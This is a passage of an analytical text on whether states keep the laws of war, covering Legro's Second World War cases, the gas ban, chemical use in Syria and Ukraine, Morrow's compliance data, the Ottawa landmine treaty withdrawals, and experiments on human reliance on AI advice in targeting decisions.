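Legro compared two predictions. If compliance depended on a rule's strength on paper, states should have kept the submarine rule and abandoned the promise not to bomb cities, with gas somewhere in between. If it depended on military culture, each state should have kept the limits on weapons that its own forces did not want to use, whatever the treaties required. He judged culture from documents such as plans, manuals, exercises and internal correspondence, then checked both predictions against eight cases, each pairing a country with a weapon. Seven of the cases follow.

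| Case | Prediction from the rule's strength | Prediction from military culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, submarines | Restraint | Breach | Breach |
| Britain, submarines | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint until Germany had broken the rule |
| United States, submarines | Restraint | Restraint | Breach |
| Britain, bombing | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Germany, bombing | Breach | Restraint | Restraint at first |
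| Britain, gas | Mixed | Restraint | Restraint |
| Germany, gas | Mixed | Restraint | Restraint |

The eighth case was another country's restraint with gas. Military culture fits seven of the eight cases. The strength of the rule fits three and a half, because a rule of middling strength predicts a mixed result, so each case of a state holding back from using gas counts as half a fit.

The lead is large, but the evidence for it is thin. Coin tosses would get seven or more of the eight cases right about once in 28 tries. The cases also depend on one another, since Britain and Germany each held back from gas partly because the other did. If the three gas cases count as one, culture predicts five of six cases correctly, and coin tosses would do at least that well about once in nine tries.

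Some of the coding is also open to dispute. Legro treats Germany as restrained in the air at first because its air force mainly supported the army. Someone who counts Warsaw as a breach would code that case the other way, and the score would become six to four and a half. Legro also classified each service's culture himself, knowing how each case had ended. Culture is easy to see in hindsight, and a service's documents usually contain several opinions about how to fight.

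Even with those corrections, the rule that looked strongest in law held up worst, however one codes culture. Legro did not conclude that the rules were useless. Germany loosened its submarine orders gradually, which suggests that the protocol and the fear of American opinion at least slowed the change.

Legro also remarked that plans the military has already made carry more weight when there is little time to decide. Before the British raid of 15 May 1940, for example, ministers facing a collapse in France chose an operation that Bomber Command had already worked out. The American submarine order is an even clearer example, although his theory gets that case wrong.

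### The American order of 7 December 1941

Legro's evidence would lead us to expect the US Navy to keep the submarine rule. Its officers thought in terms of battleships, and it trained submarines to work with the fleet against warships. The country had long valued the freedom of neutral and civilian ships at sea, and German attacks on shipping were a main reason it had entered the First World War. The order to abandon the rule surprised the Navy's captains. Dick Voge, who commanded the submarine *Sealion*, wrote that it was "as startling as the Japanese attack" (quoted in Holwitt). Voge said his crews had prepared for an orthodox and ethical war.

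The main events of the day, in Washington time, ran as follows.

- 1:25 p.m.: Japanese aircraft began their attack on Pearl Harbor, where it was 7:55 in the morning.
- About 2:30 p.m.: the Navy Department told the whole service to carry out its standing war plan, in a dispatch that survives as East Carolina University's *Execute WLP Forty Six Against Japan* (1941). The time is uncertain. The sheet bears the times 19:30 and 19:40 without a time zone, and 2:30 p.m. is right only if they are Greenwich time.
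- During the afternoon: Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet from Manila, sent his submarines to sea. Holwitt argues that Hart also gave his own order for unrestricted warfare hours before Washington did.
- 5:52 p.m.: Stark issued his order to all forces, about four and a half hours after the first bombs fell.
- 4:10 p.m. on 8 December: Roosevelt signed the declaration of war, more than 22 hours after Stark's order.

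Hart could act early because he knew what Stark wanted. Wisecup relates that Captain James Fife, a respected submariner, had told Hart and his staff in person what Stark intended. This supports Holwitt's main argument, as summarised in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, that the Navy did not change its policy only because of Pearl Harbor, as is commonly believed. The attack determined only the timing of a change that Stark and his planner were already preparing.

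That may be why predictions based on military culture are wrong here. Legro studies the beliefs of a whole service, but a handful of senior officers made this decision. Nobody consulted the captains, so their beliefs had no influence. They readily accepted the order when it came. Barney Sieglaff, the duty officer on the submarine *Tautog*, later asked who could have moral qualms about killing Japanese after the carnage at Pearl Harbor.

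The Navy had no military need to decide so quickly. American torpedoes often ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode, and Holwitt says these faults lasted until October 1943, more than 21 months into the war. By the end of 1942 American submarines had sunk 180 ships, about as many as German submarines sank in two months of that year. The government would have lost very little by taking a few weeks to consult its lawyers and its cabinet.

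In the longer run the campaign was a great military success, so the temptation to break the rule was real. American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, about 4.8 million tons, and the Japanese cabinet told parliament after the surrender that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat. Of 122,000 Japanese merchant sailors, 27,000 died. The blockade also cut food supplies to soldiers and civilians, and many starved.

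The Navy never changed the rule to match what it was doing. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on a war patrol carried written authorisation for unrestricted warfare because the practice was still illegal. When the Navy reissued its instructions on the law of naval warfare in April 1944, they still required captains to follow the 1930 treaty.

The leaders of the submarine force did not replace the legal limit they had discarded. In late 1943 Lieutenant Commander Slade Cutter of the *Seahorse*, following orders to sink all Japanese shipping, destroyed several small wooden boats called sampans. The fleet still exempted hospital ships and vessels promised safe passage. In April 1945 the submarine *Queenfish* sank the *Awa Maru*, which had been promised safe passage. More than 2,000 people died, and the Navy court-martialled the submarine's captain.

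The order came up again at Nuremberg, where Dönitz stood trial for waging the same kind of war. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific fleet, told the tribunal that the United States had fought this way from its first day in the war (Starrett, *Whatever Sinks Your Boat*). The judges found that Dönitz had violated the protocol, but because of British and American practice they did not base his sentence on those violations.

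### Why gas stayed in the depots

The ban on gas came close to failing several times. In June 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in England, which would have made Britain the first to break the protocol. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain. They advised against it, and he gave way, complaining that he could not fight the clergy and the generals at once. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using gas against Japanese troops holding out on Pacific islands.

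Historians have offered four main explanations for why none of this led to gas attacks. The best known is deterrence. Japan used gas in China, whose army could not reply in kind, but not against American forces, who could. Italy likewise used it on Ethiopians. German chemists had discovered the nerve agent tabun, and factories made some 12,000 tons of it. When Hitler asked about it in 1943, Otto Ambros of the company IG Farben told him that the Allies probably knew of such agents too. They did not, but the mistaken belief helped the ban survive. Deterrence explains the last months of the war less well. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against American cities, yet the United States still did not use gas.

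Another explanation is that gas was not very useful. Soldiers had masks, the wind could turn, and contaminated ground slowed an army that wanted to advance. Germany also relied on horses, which are hard to protect. This fits the German campaigns of 1939 to 1941, but it does not explain restraint in a defensive war, when slowing the enemy would have helped, or at Pacific strongholds where defenders sheltered in caves.

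Unpreparedness explains why Germany and Britain did not use gas in 1939 or 1940, when neither had enough gas, or enough aircraft and shells to deliver it, for a long exchange. By 1944 all the main powers had large stocks, so a lack of supplies can't be the reason they still held back.

Richard Price (1997), in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, argued that the ban itself did much to restrain the use of gas. Governments had condemned gas before any army had an effective version of it, so it never became an ordinary weapon, and leaders thought of its use as crossing a line. Price acknowledged that European states had applied the rule less strictly against peoples they regarded as uncivilised, and Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia supports this. The Nazi leadership also murdered millions of people with gas in extermination camps, so horror of gas was not what restrained it on the battlefield.

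These explanations overlap more than the debate suggests. Armies were unprepared in 1939 partly because officers did not expect to use gas, in part because a treaty forbade it. Legro would describe the officers' dislike of gas as culture, and Price would describe it as the result of a norm. Fear of retaliation probably mattered most between Britain and Germany, which each had cities within the other's range, and the taboo probably mattered more for the United States in 1945.

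Accidents give some support to Legro's view. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard bombs, and the gas injured more than 600 people and killed over 80. According to Wikisum, both sides ignored incidents that could have excused chemical war, because gas did not suit British bombing plans or German tactics on land. By contrast, the same governments had earlier treated stray bombs on London as a reason to attack capitals.

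### Iraq and Syria

Since 1945, governments that broke the ban on gas have mostly used it against people who could not retaliate. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a gas attack on Halabja. Other governments did little to punish Iraq. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the 1925 protocol. It forbids states to make or keep chemical weapons, prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare, and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), check compliance.

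In August 2013 a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government, which then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria's forces went on to use chlorine, which has many civilian uses, and some sarin that they had not declared. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at the airbase the aircraft had flown from, but a year later the government killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma. OPCW investigators held the Syrian air force responsible for several of these attacks, including Douma, and in 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria gave up most of its stockpile under threat of force, but later strikes and votes did not stop the attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government denied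 using chemical weapons until it fell in December 2024.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has strained the part of the ban that was least clear in 1925, its coverage of tear gas. Tear gas is legal for police and illegal in combat. The United States used large amounts of it in Vietnam, arguing that the 1925 protocol did not cover it. In Ukraine, drones drop grenades of CS, a common tear gas, into trenches, and soldiers who run out to breathe are exposed to shells and other drones.

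Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine samples from an attack on border guards near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, and OPCW (2024) found CS in them. Inspectors confirmed CS at the front again in a report published in February 2025 (OPCW, 2025). In June, they reported finding it in grenades and soil, with traces on the frame of a wrecked drone (OPCW, 2025).

None of this established who had dropped the grenades. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* took the first result to implicate Russia in another breach. But according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW's staff said their mandate was to determine whether the grenades had been on the front lines, not where they came from.

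Ukraine tried to close that gap with its own investigation, which the OPCW published in November 2026. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes it as the first to link the gas to Russia's military. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026), Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication from a defunct channel. The OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards.

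Ukraine's count of chemical incidents rose from at least 4,600 in November 2024 (FDD, 2024) to about 14,000 two years later, and the monthly rate rose from roughly 140 to 390. The count comes from one side in the war, and better reporting could account for some of the rise. By the same count, soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of the incidents.

In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using a more dangerous agent, chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said they also had evidence of this. They described Russian use of chemical agents as widespread, and the Dutch linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to it. Russia denies all of this and accuses Ukraine of the same. Its envoy said Ukrainian forces had fired chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to Aleshin (2026) on the Russian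 state news site Vesti.

Both governments therefore still treat the use of gas as something to deny. Denial also makes the ban harder to enforce, because other states first have to agree on what happened. In November 2026 more than 30 countries called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents as a method of warfare (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*).

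## Treaty compliance across many wars, and the landmine ban since 2025

Legro's eight cases come from a single war, and one or two unusual decisions could change the score. The political scientist James Morrow assembled a much larger sample to see whether treaties restrain armies in general. Morrow reported early results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and developed them into a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). The figures below come from a draft of the book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009).

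### How Morrow scored a century of wars

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a dataset of wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. The dataset divides each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other, and records how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including the use of gas and the treatment of prisoners and civilians. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases.

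The coders worked mainly from historians' accounts. They judged how serious and how frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the two judgments into four levels.

- Full compliance: no reported violations.
- High compliance: minor violations, or major ones that were infrequent.
- Low compliance: frequent major violations by an army that had not abandoned the rule altogether.
- Noncompliance: many major violations on a massive scale.

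The coders had evidence for 947 cases and scored 41 per cent of them as full compliance, 32 per cent as high, 21 per cent as low and 6 per cent as noncompliance. The labels are generous, since an army that occasionally murdered prisoners could still score "high". The cases are also not independent. The First World War, with eleven Allied states against four Central Powers, accounts for up to 44 pairs of opponents, and armies on the same side often behaved alike for the same reasons.

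### Which rules armies kept

Compliance depended on the subject of a rule more than on almost anything else Morrow measured. He ranked eight subjects by average compliance, leaving out declarations of war, which happen only once.

| Rank | Subject | Who is able to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Only troops whose commanders issue them |
| 2 | Armistices and ceasefires | Mostly local commanders |
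| 3 | Conduct at sea | Ship captains |
| 4 | Bombing from the air | Pilots and their commanders |
| 5 | Cultural property | Soldiers and junior officers |
| 6 | Wounded enemies | Any soldier |
| 7 | Prisoners | Any soldier |
| 8 | Civilians | Any soldier |

Morrow attributes poorer compliance with some rules to the larger number of people who can break them. A government can keep gas shells locked away, but it has to give its infantry rifles. The enemy may also mistake crimes by individual soldiers for policy and retaliate, and in the repeated game such mistakes can start a cycle of revenge that neither government chose. By the same logic, a rule that every crew or duty officer must check each target carefully probably belongs near the bottom of the table.

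The top of the ranking should be read with some caution. The coders scored an army as keeping the gas rule if specialist histories reported no use of gas, and they assumed that any state could have made it. Many of these armies neither had gas nor wanted it, so the war never tested their promise. Conduct at sea ranks third, even though both Germany and the United States abandoned the submarine rule in the Second World War. In most of the other wars, sinking merchant ships brought much less advantage.

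### Retaliation and ratification

Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. Opposing sides had the same level of compliance in 54 per cent of comparisons and were within one level of each other in 93 per cent. This could reflect retaliation, but also the shared conditions of a brutal war. Morrow used a statistical method intended to separate the two and still found reciprocity. He could not trace it from one violation to the next, because no record lists every violation in order.

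Retaliation mostly stayed within the subject of the original breach, so breaking one rule doesn't usually lead to violations of rules on other subjects. An army that abused prisoners risked the same treatment of its own captured soldiers, but Morrow found little sign that its enemies responded by, for example, attacking its merchant ships.

Ratification made almost no difference in the raw figures. Full compliance occurred in 42 per cent of cases where both enemies had ratified the latest treaty on the subject, and in 39 per cent of the others. An effect appeared only after Morrow adjusted for the subject, the type of government and other factors. When both sides had ratified, each responded to the other's violations between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly than in other cases. Stronger retaliation deters breaches, but it also makes one side's breach more likely to end the other's restraint.

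The effect of ratification depended on the type of government. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied with it better than democracies that had not, which had the worst record of any group. Bombing accounts for about a third of that record, because democracies conducted most of the century's big bombing campaigns and no treaty on bombing was ever in force. Among other governments, ratifying made little difference beyond the added fear of retaliation. Combined compliance by both sides of a warring pair was worst when only one side had ratified.

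The data give only mixed support to Schelling's argument for clear lines. Morrow expected armies to respond more strongly to a clear violation than to a disputed one. He found no such difference when both sides had ratified the treaty, but the sample contained only ten disputed violations in such cases.

### Early breaches and late ones

Morrow also recorded, where he could, the date each side first broke a rule. The daily risk of a first breach was highest at the start of a war, fell by more than a third within ten days, and after a year was about an eighth of its starting level. Once one side had broken a rule, the estimated chance that the other would follow within five days was about five in six.

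Desperation does not seem to be the usual reason for a first breach, since few came late and from the losing side. Morrow found only nine cases in which a rule held for at least a year and then failed badly, and the side that broke it was clearly losing in just one of them. In that case, in late 1915, Serbia's retreating army marched some 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners across the Albanian mountains, and many of them died. Calculation explains early breaches better. Morrow examined seventeen serious ones that his statistics had not predicted, and judged that in at least eleven the side that broke the rule gained more than retaliation could take back. For example, Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians, and Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate in kind.

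The risk of a violation could fall during a war even if no army became safer. If some armies intend from the outset to break a rule, they will do so in the first weeks, and the armies still keeping it will be the more careful ones. Practical drift would also produce early violations.

The dates also mark only the first breach, however small. Britain's bombing of Germany grew over nearly two years from raids on industry to attacks on whole towns. Morrow found worse compliance in bloodier wars and among states that went on to lose. Alexander Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, argued that governments turn to killing civilians when a long war of attrition makes them desperate to win or to reduce their own losses. Time pressure during a campaign may therefore affect how far a government goes after breaking a rule more than whether it breaks the rule.

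### A study that found no effect

In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), the political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied the intentional killing of civilians in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva conventions killed fewer enemy civilians than non-members did. This held for democracies, and for wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars, and when they had sweeping aims such as conquest.

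The choice of subject explains only part of the conflict with Morrow. Civilians rank last in his table, and an effect on truces or prisoners would not appear in a study of civilian deaths. But Morrow also found that joint ratification helped most on subjects where any soldier can break the rule, which include the treatment of civilians.

The two studies also measured different things. Valentino and his colleagues estimated numbers of deaths, which are far higher in the worst wars than in the rest, while Morrow used a four-level scale that compresses those differences. An army that went from frequent killings to occasional ones would move up a level on Morrow's scale but might barely change a statistical result dominated by a few huge massacres.

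Governments also choose which treaties to join. A government that already intends to spare prisoners has little reason to refuse a treaty about them, so its later good conduct may result from that intention rather than the treaty. Morrow treats ratification by a democracy as a signal of how it intends to act. This selection makes treaties look more effective than they are. It could explain part of Morrow's positive result, but it could not easily produce the other study's finding of no effect.

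Surveys can also test the mechanism, because a researcher can vary the treaty and keep everything else the same. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* tested whether treaties change what the public will accept. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. But opinions in a survey may not match decisions in a war.

There is only weak evidence that joining a treaty to limit civilian harm reduces killing. In both studies, the type of war and the incentives of the moment matter a great deal, and neither study gives much reason to expect that a signature alone will restrain an army with a strong motive to break the treaty.

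### An exit that closes when war starts

Governments wrote the 1997 Ottawa Convention with wartime pressure in mind. It bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations. The treaty still allows anti-tank mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

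Article 20 allows a member to withdraw six months after it notifies the other members, the United Nations Secretary-General and the Security Council and explains its reasons in full. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, however, its withdrawal "shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict". A country attacked five months after giving notice must therefore keep the ban until the war is over.

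Unlike most escape clauses, which are meant for emergencies, this one works only before the emergency begins, when leaders can still weigh the decision calmly. The other members also have six months to argue with them. But the clause gives a worried government a reason to leave early, because if it thinks it might want mines in a future war, it has to leave while it is still at peace.

### Five governments leave in peacetime

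Lithuania first withdrew from a related treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has the same withdrawal clause as the landmine ban. The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and remain deadly for years. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024, citing Russia's use of cluster munitions in Ukraine and Lithuania's need for every available means of defence. Latvia, Estonia, Poland and Finland had never joined. Dozens of governments expressed regret, but on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention.

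Twelve days later the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. Finland followed in April. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Security vs. Norms* summarises their shared argument that they had not accounted for a Russian attack on European states when they joined, and that Russia now uses mines the ban forbids them to use. Each government also had its own concerns.

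| Country | Notice | Out from | Particular reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acting together with its neighbours; its defence minister said it had no plans to make, stockpile or use the mines |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Giving its army more room for manoeuvre if Russia threatened |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Refusing limits that Russia does not accept, as with cluster munitions |
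| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | A border with Russia of about 1,340 kilometres and an army built on conscripts and reservists |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | New fortifications along its borders with Belarus and Russia's Kaliningrad region |

The best evidence for the military argument is Ukraine's failed offensive of 2023, in which dense Russian minefields did much to stop the advance. Those fields relied heavily on anti-tank mines, which the convention permits. Antipersonnel mines add to them mainly by making it dangerous for engineers to clear a path on foot. The argument against antipersonnel mines is the harm to civilians. Global Rift reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84 per cent of them civilians.

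UN officials and many delegations criticised the departures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, which calls them the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The critics did not claim that the departures were illegal. At UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) on the annual Landmine Monitor report, a speaker said the five countries could lawfully leave because none was at war.

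All five states that left the ban still belong to an older agreement, the amended mines protocol of 1996, which requires armies to record minefields and, in many cases, to fence and mark them. Russia belongs to it too. The five have moved from a total ban to a set of conditions, which is harder for outsiders to check.

### Ukraine's "suspension"

Ukraine, which ratified the mine ban in 2005, could not leave in the same way because it was at war. It entered the full-scale war with more than three million Soviet-made mines that it had promised to destroy but had not. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered such mines around Izium in 2022. In November 2024 the United States decided to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines. Mine survivors joined a protest against the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia later that month, according to Human Rights Watch's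 *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). The Landmine Monitor also found signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones, according to UN News (2025).

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention. The foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an advantage nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined, and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence under the UN Charter (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

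Article 20 would have kept a withdrawal from taking effect until the war ended. In July Ukraine instead passed a law that purported "to suspend the operation" of the treaty. The government introduced, adopted and signed it within days and without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Ukraine told the United Nations that the suspension applied from 18 July.

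The convention has no procedure for suspension, so Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties. Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, provided that the parties did not foresee the change and that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis for their consent. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. A simpler objection is that governments that ban a weapon "under any circumstances" have foreseen war, and that Ukraine knew when it joined that Russia was not a member.

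Ukraine's strongest argument for suspending the mine ban is about fairness rather than treaty law. In his review *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, the legal scholar Eric Posner notes that a state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, because it gains from doing so even if the enemy breaks the rule too. Ukraine was in a worse position because Russia had never accepted the mine ban. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) interprets the suspension as an attempt to restore reciprocity with Russia. Britain and France reserved the right to reply in kind when they joined the 1925 ban on gas, but the drafters of the mine ban deliberately left out such a right.

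*States Parties Affirm* (Norwegian People's Aid, 2025) records that Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, had warned that the consequences could reach far beyond the landmine ban. The ban on chemical weapons also uses the words "under any circumstances", so the argument that war allows a country to suspend one treaty could also be applied to the other. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with it, but imposed no penalty.

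As of late 2026, the dispute has not changed since that meeting. Ukraine regards the treaty as suspended, while the other members regard Ukraine as still bound by it. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance, found that Ukraine had still not filed a formal notice of withdrawal as of August 2026. The treaty now has 162 members, including Ukraine.

### What the clause changed

Article 20 did not stop Ukraine from using mines. Mine Action Review describes Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling as the most serious violations in the convention's history, and it urges Ukraine not to acquire mines by any method, including 3D printing. Some of the reported use came before the suspension, so the July law probably put a new legal label on what the army was already doing. The same group says that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. That might reflect some Ukrainian restraint, but it might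 equally reflect Russia's larger stocks and the long lines it has had to defend, and nobody can observe how many mines Ukraine would have laid without the treaty.

Morrow's results gave reason to expect trouble here, because only one of the two enemies had ratified the treaty, the combination with the worst record in his data. The threat of retaliation could not restrain Ukraine when Russia was already laying mines. The clause could keep Ukraine in the treaty, but it could not create the mutual restraint that was missing.

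Its legal effect was larger, because Ukraine could not make its use of mines lawful by leaving, and the other members could cite the text to reject the suspension. Ukraine must still clear its mined land by 1 December 2033. When the war ends, it will also still have to destroy its stocks, unless it then leaves by the agreed procedure. Mine Action Review wants Ukraine to prosecute offenders under its own law, which would be a much weaker demand if the treaty no longer applied.

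Article 20 required the five countries that left only to wait six months and explain their reasons. It never restrained them in war, because they left before any war reached them. Poland said in December 2025 that it planned to make antipersonnel mines again, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in late November that Europe was again planning for the weapon. No evidence shows that Article 20 caused these governments to leave when they did, and fear of Russia is enough to explain it. Still, a government that waited until Russia attacked would have lost the chance to leave lawfully.

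Landmine casualty figures don't show whether the convention is failing. The 2025 total was the highest since 2020, but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria, and neither country has ever joined the ban.

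## Experiments, soldier surveys and accident inquiries on deciding under time pressure

Treaty records show whether armies kept a rule, but they contain little about the soldiers and officers who had to apply it with a target in view. Evidence about them comes from experiments on volunteers, surveys of troops at war and inquiries into fatal mistakes. Experiments can isolate a cause, but no lives depend on the participants' answers. Investigators study real deaths but seldom see the occasions when the same habits did no harm.

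### Advice from a machine, with seconds to choose

A rule that a person must approve each strike protects civilians only if that person sometimes rejects a target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, may make rejections rare.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for automation bias in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten pictures under a time limit. After most answers they received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing, and made the advice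 right or wrong at random.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer on its advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for the best informed. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

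But the participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, so a change of answer is weak evidence of bias.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a shorter deadline. Participants had ten seconds for the easier pictures and seven for the harder ones, which hid more of the aircraft and always came later. They switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but the shorter deadline, the harder pictures or tiredness could have caused this.

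Future officers did better than the public in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 run with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

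Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. The cadets volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They also answered three years after the public did, and ChatGPT was released in between. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, with 77 per cent correct during practice against the public's 52 per cent, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

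Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups distrusted algorithms about equally, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably far too high. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count seems to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

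Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this sensible, and outside the laboratory it would be. But in the experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets were trusting a label. A good record can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people caught fewer errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

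Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a duty officer using targeting software often sees the machine's suggestion first and has no earlier judgement to defend. The experiments measured only mistakes made by following bad advice, so they could not measure how often someone overlooks a danger because the machine gave no alert.

Studies outside the military examine time more directly. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants tended to defer more to a wrong AI when the stakes were higher. Those who took longer more often kept their own answer when it was correct, but they also rejected more good advice. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful or more stubborn. Swaroop and colleagues imposed time pressure in a 2024 experiment with logic puzzles and found that it changed which forms of AI help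 were useful.

Refusing a machine's help can also be a mistake when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment in which 35 medical providers making decisions about injured patients were more likely to choose correctly when an AI summarised the case and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI support. Targeting staff may benefit in the same way if the software is good. However, a hospital usually learns what happened to the patient, while a staff that orders a strike may never learn who was in the building.

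### What the public will accept to end a war sooner

The aircraft experiments concern seconds. Survey researchers have tried to recreate the choices that leaders and voters face under campaign time pressure.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans in 2015 about an imaginary war in which Iran had attacked first and American troops were dying. The president could continue a ground invasion, which was expected to kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. Different groups of respondents read about different strikes.

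| Strike on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

The last figure comes from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017). In the scenario with 100,000 deaths, the majority accepted killing five Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved. At two million deaths, nearly half accepted killing a hundred. Approval was higher if the president had already decided to strike, with about 60 per cent approving of the strike that killed two million, according to Stanford News (2017). In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange about the study, Sagan and Valentino describe Americans' commitment to sparing civilians as "shallow".

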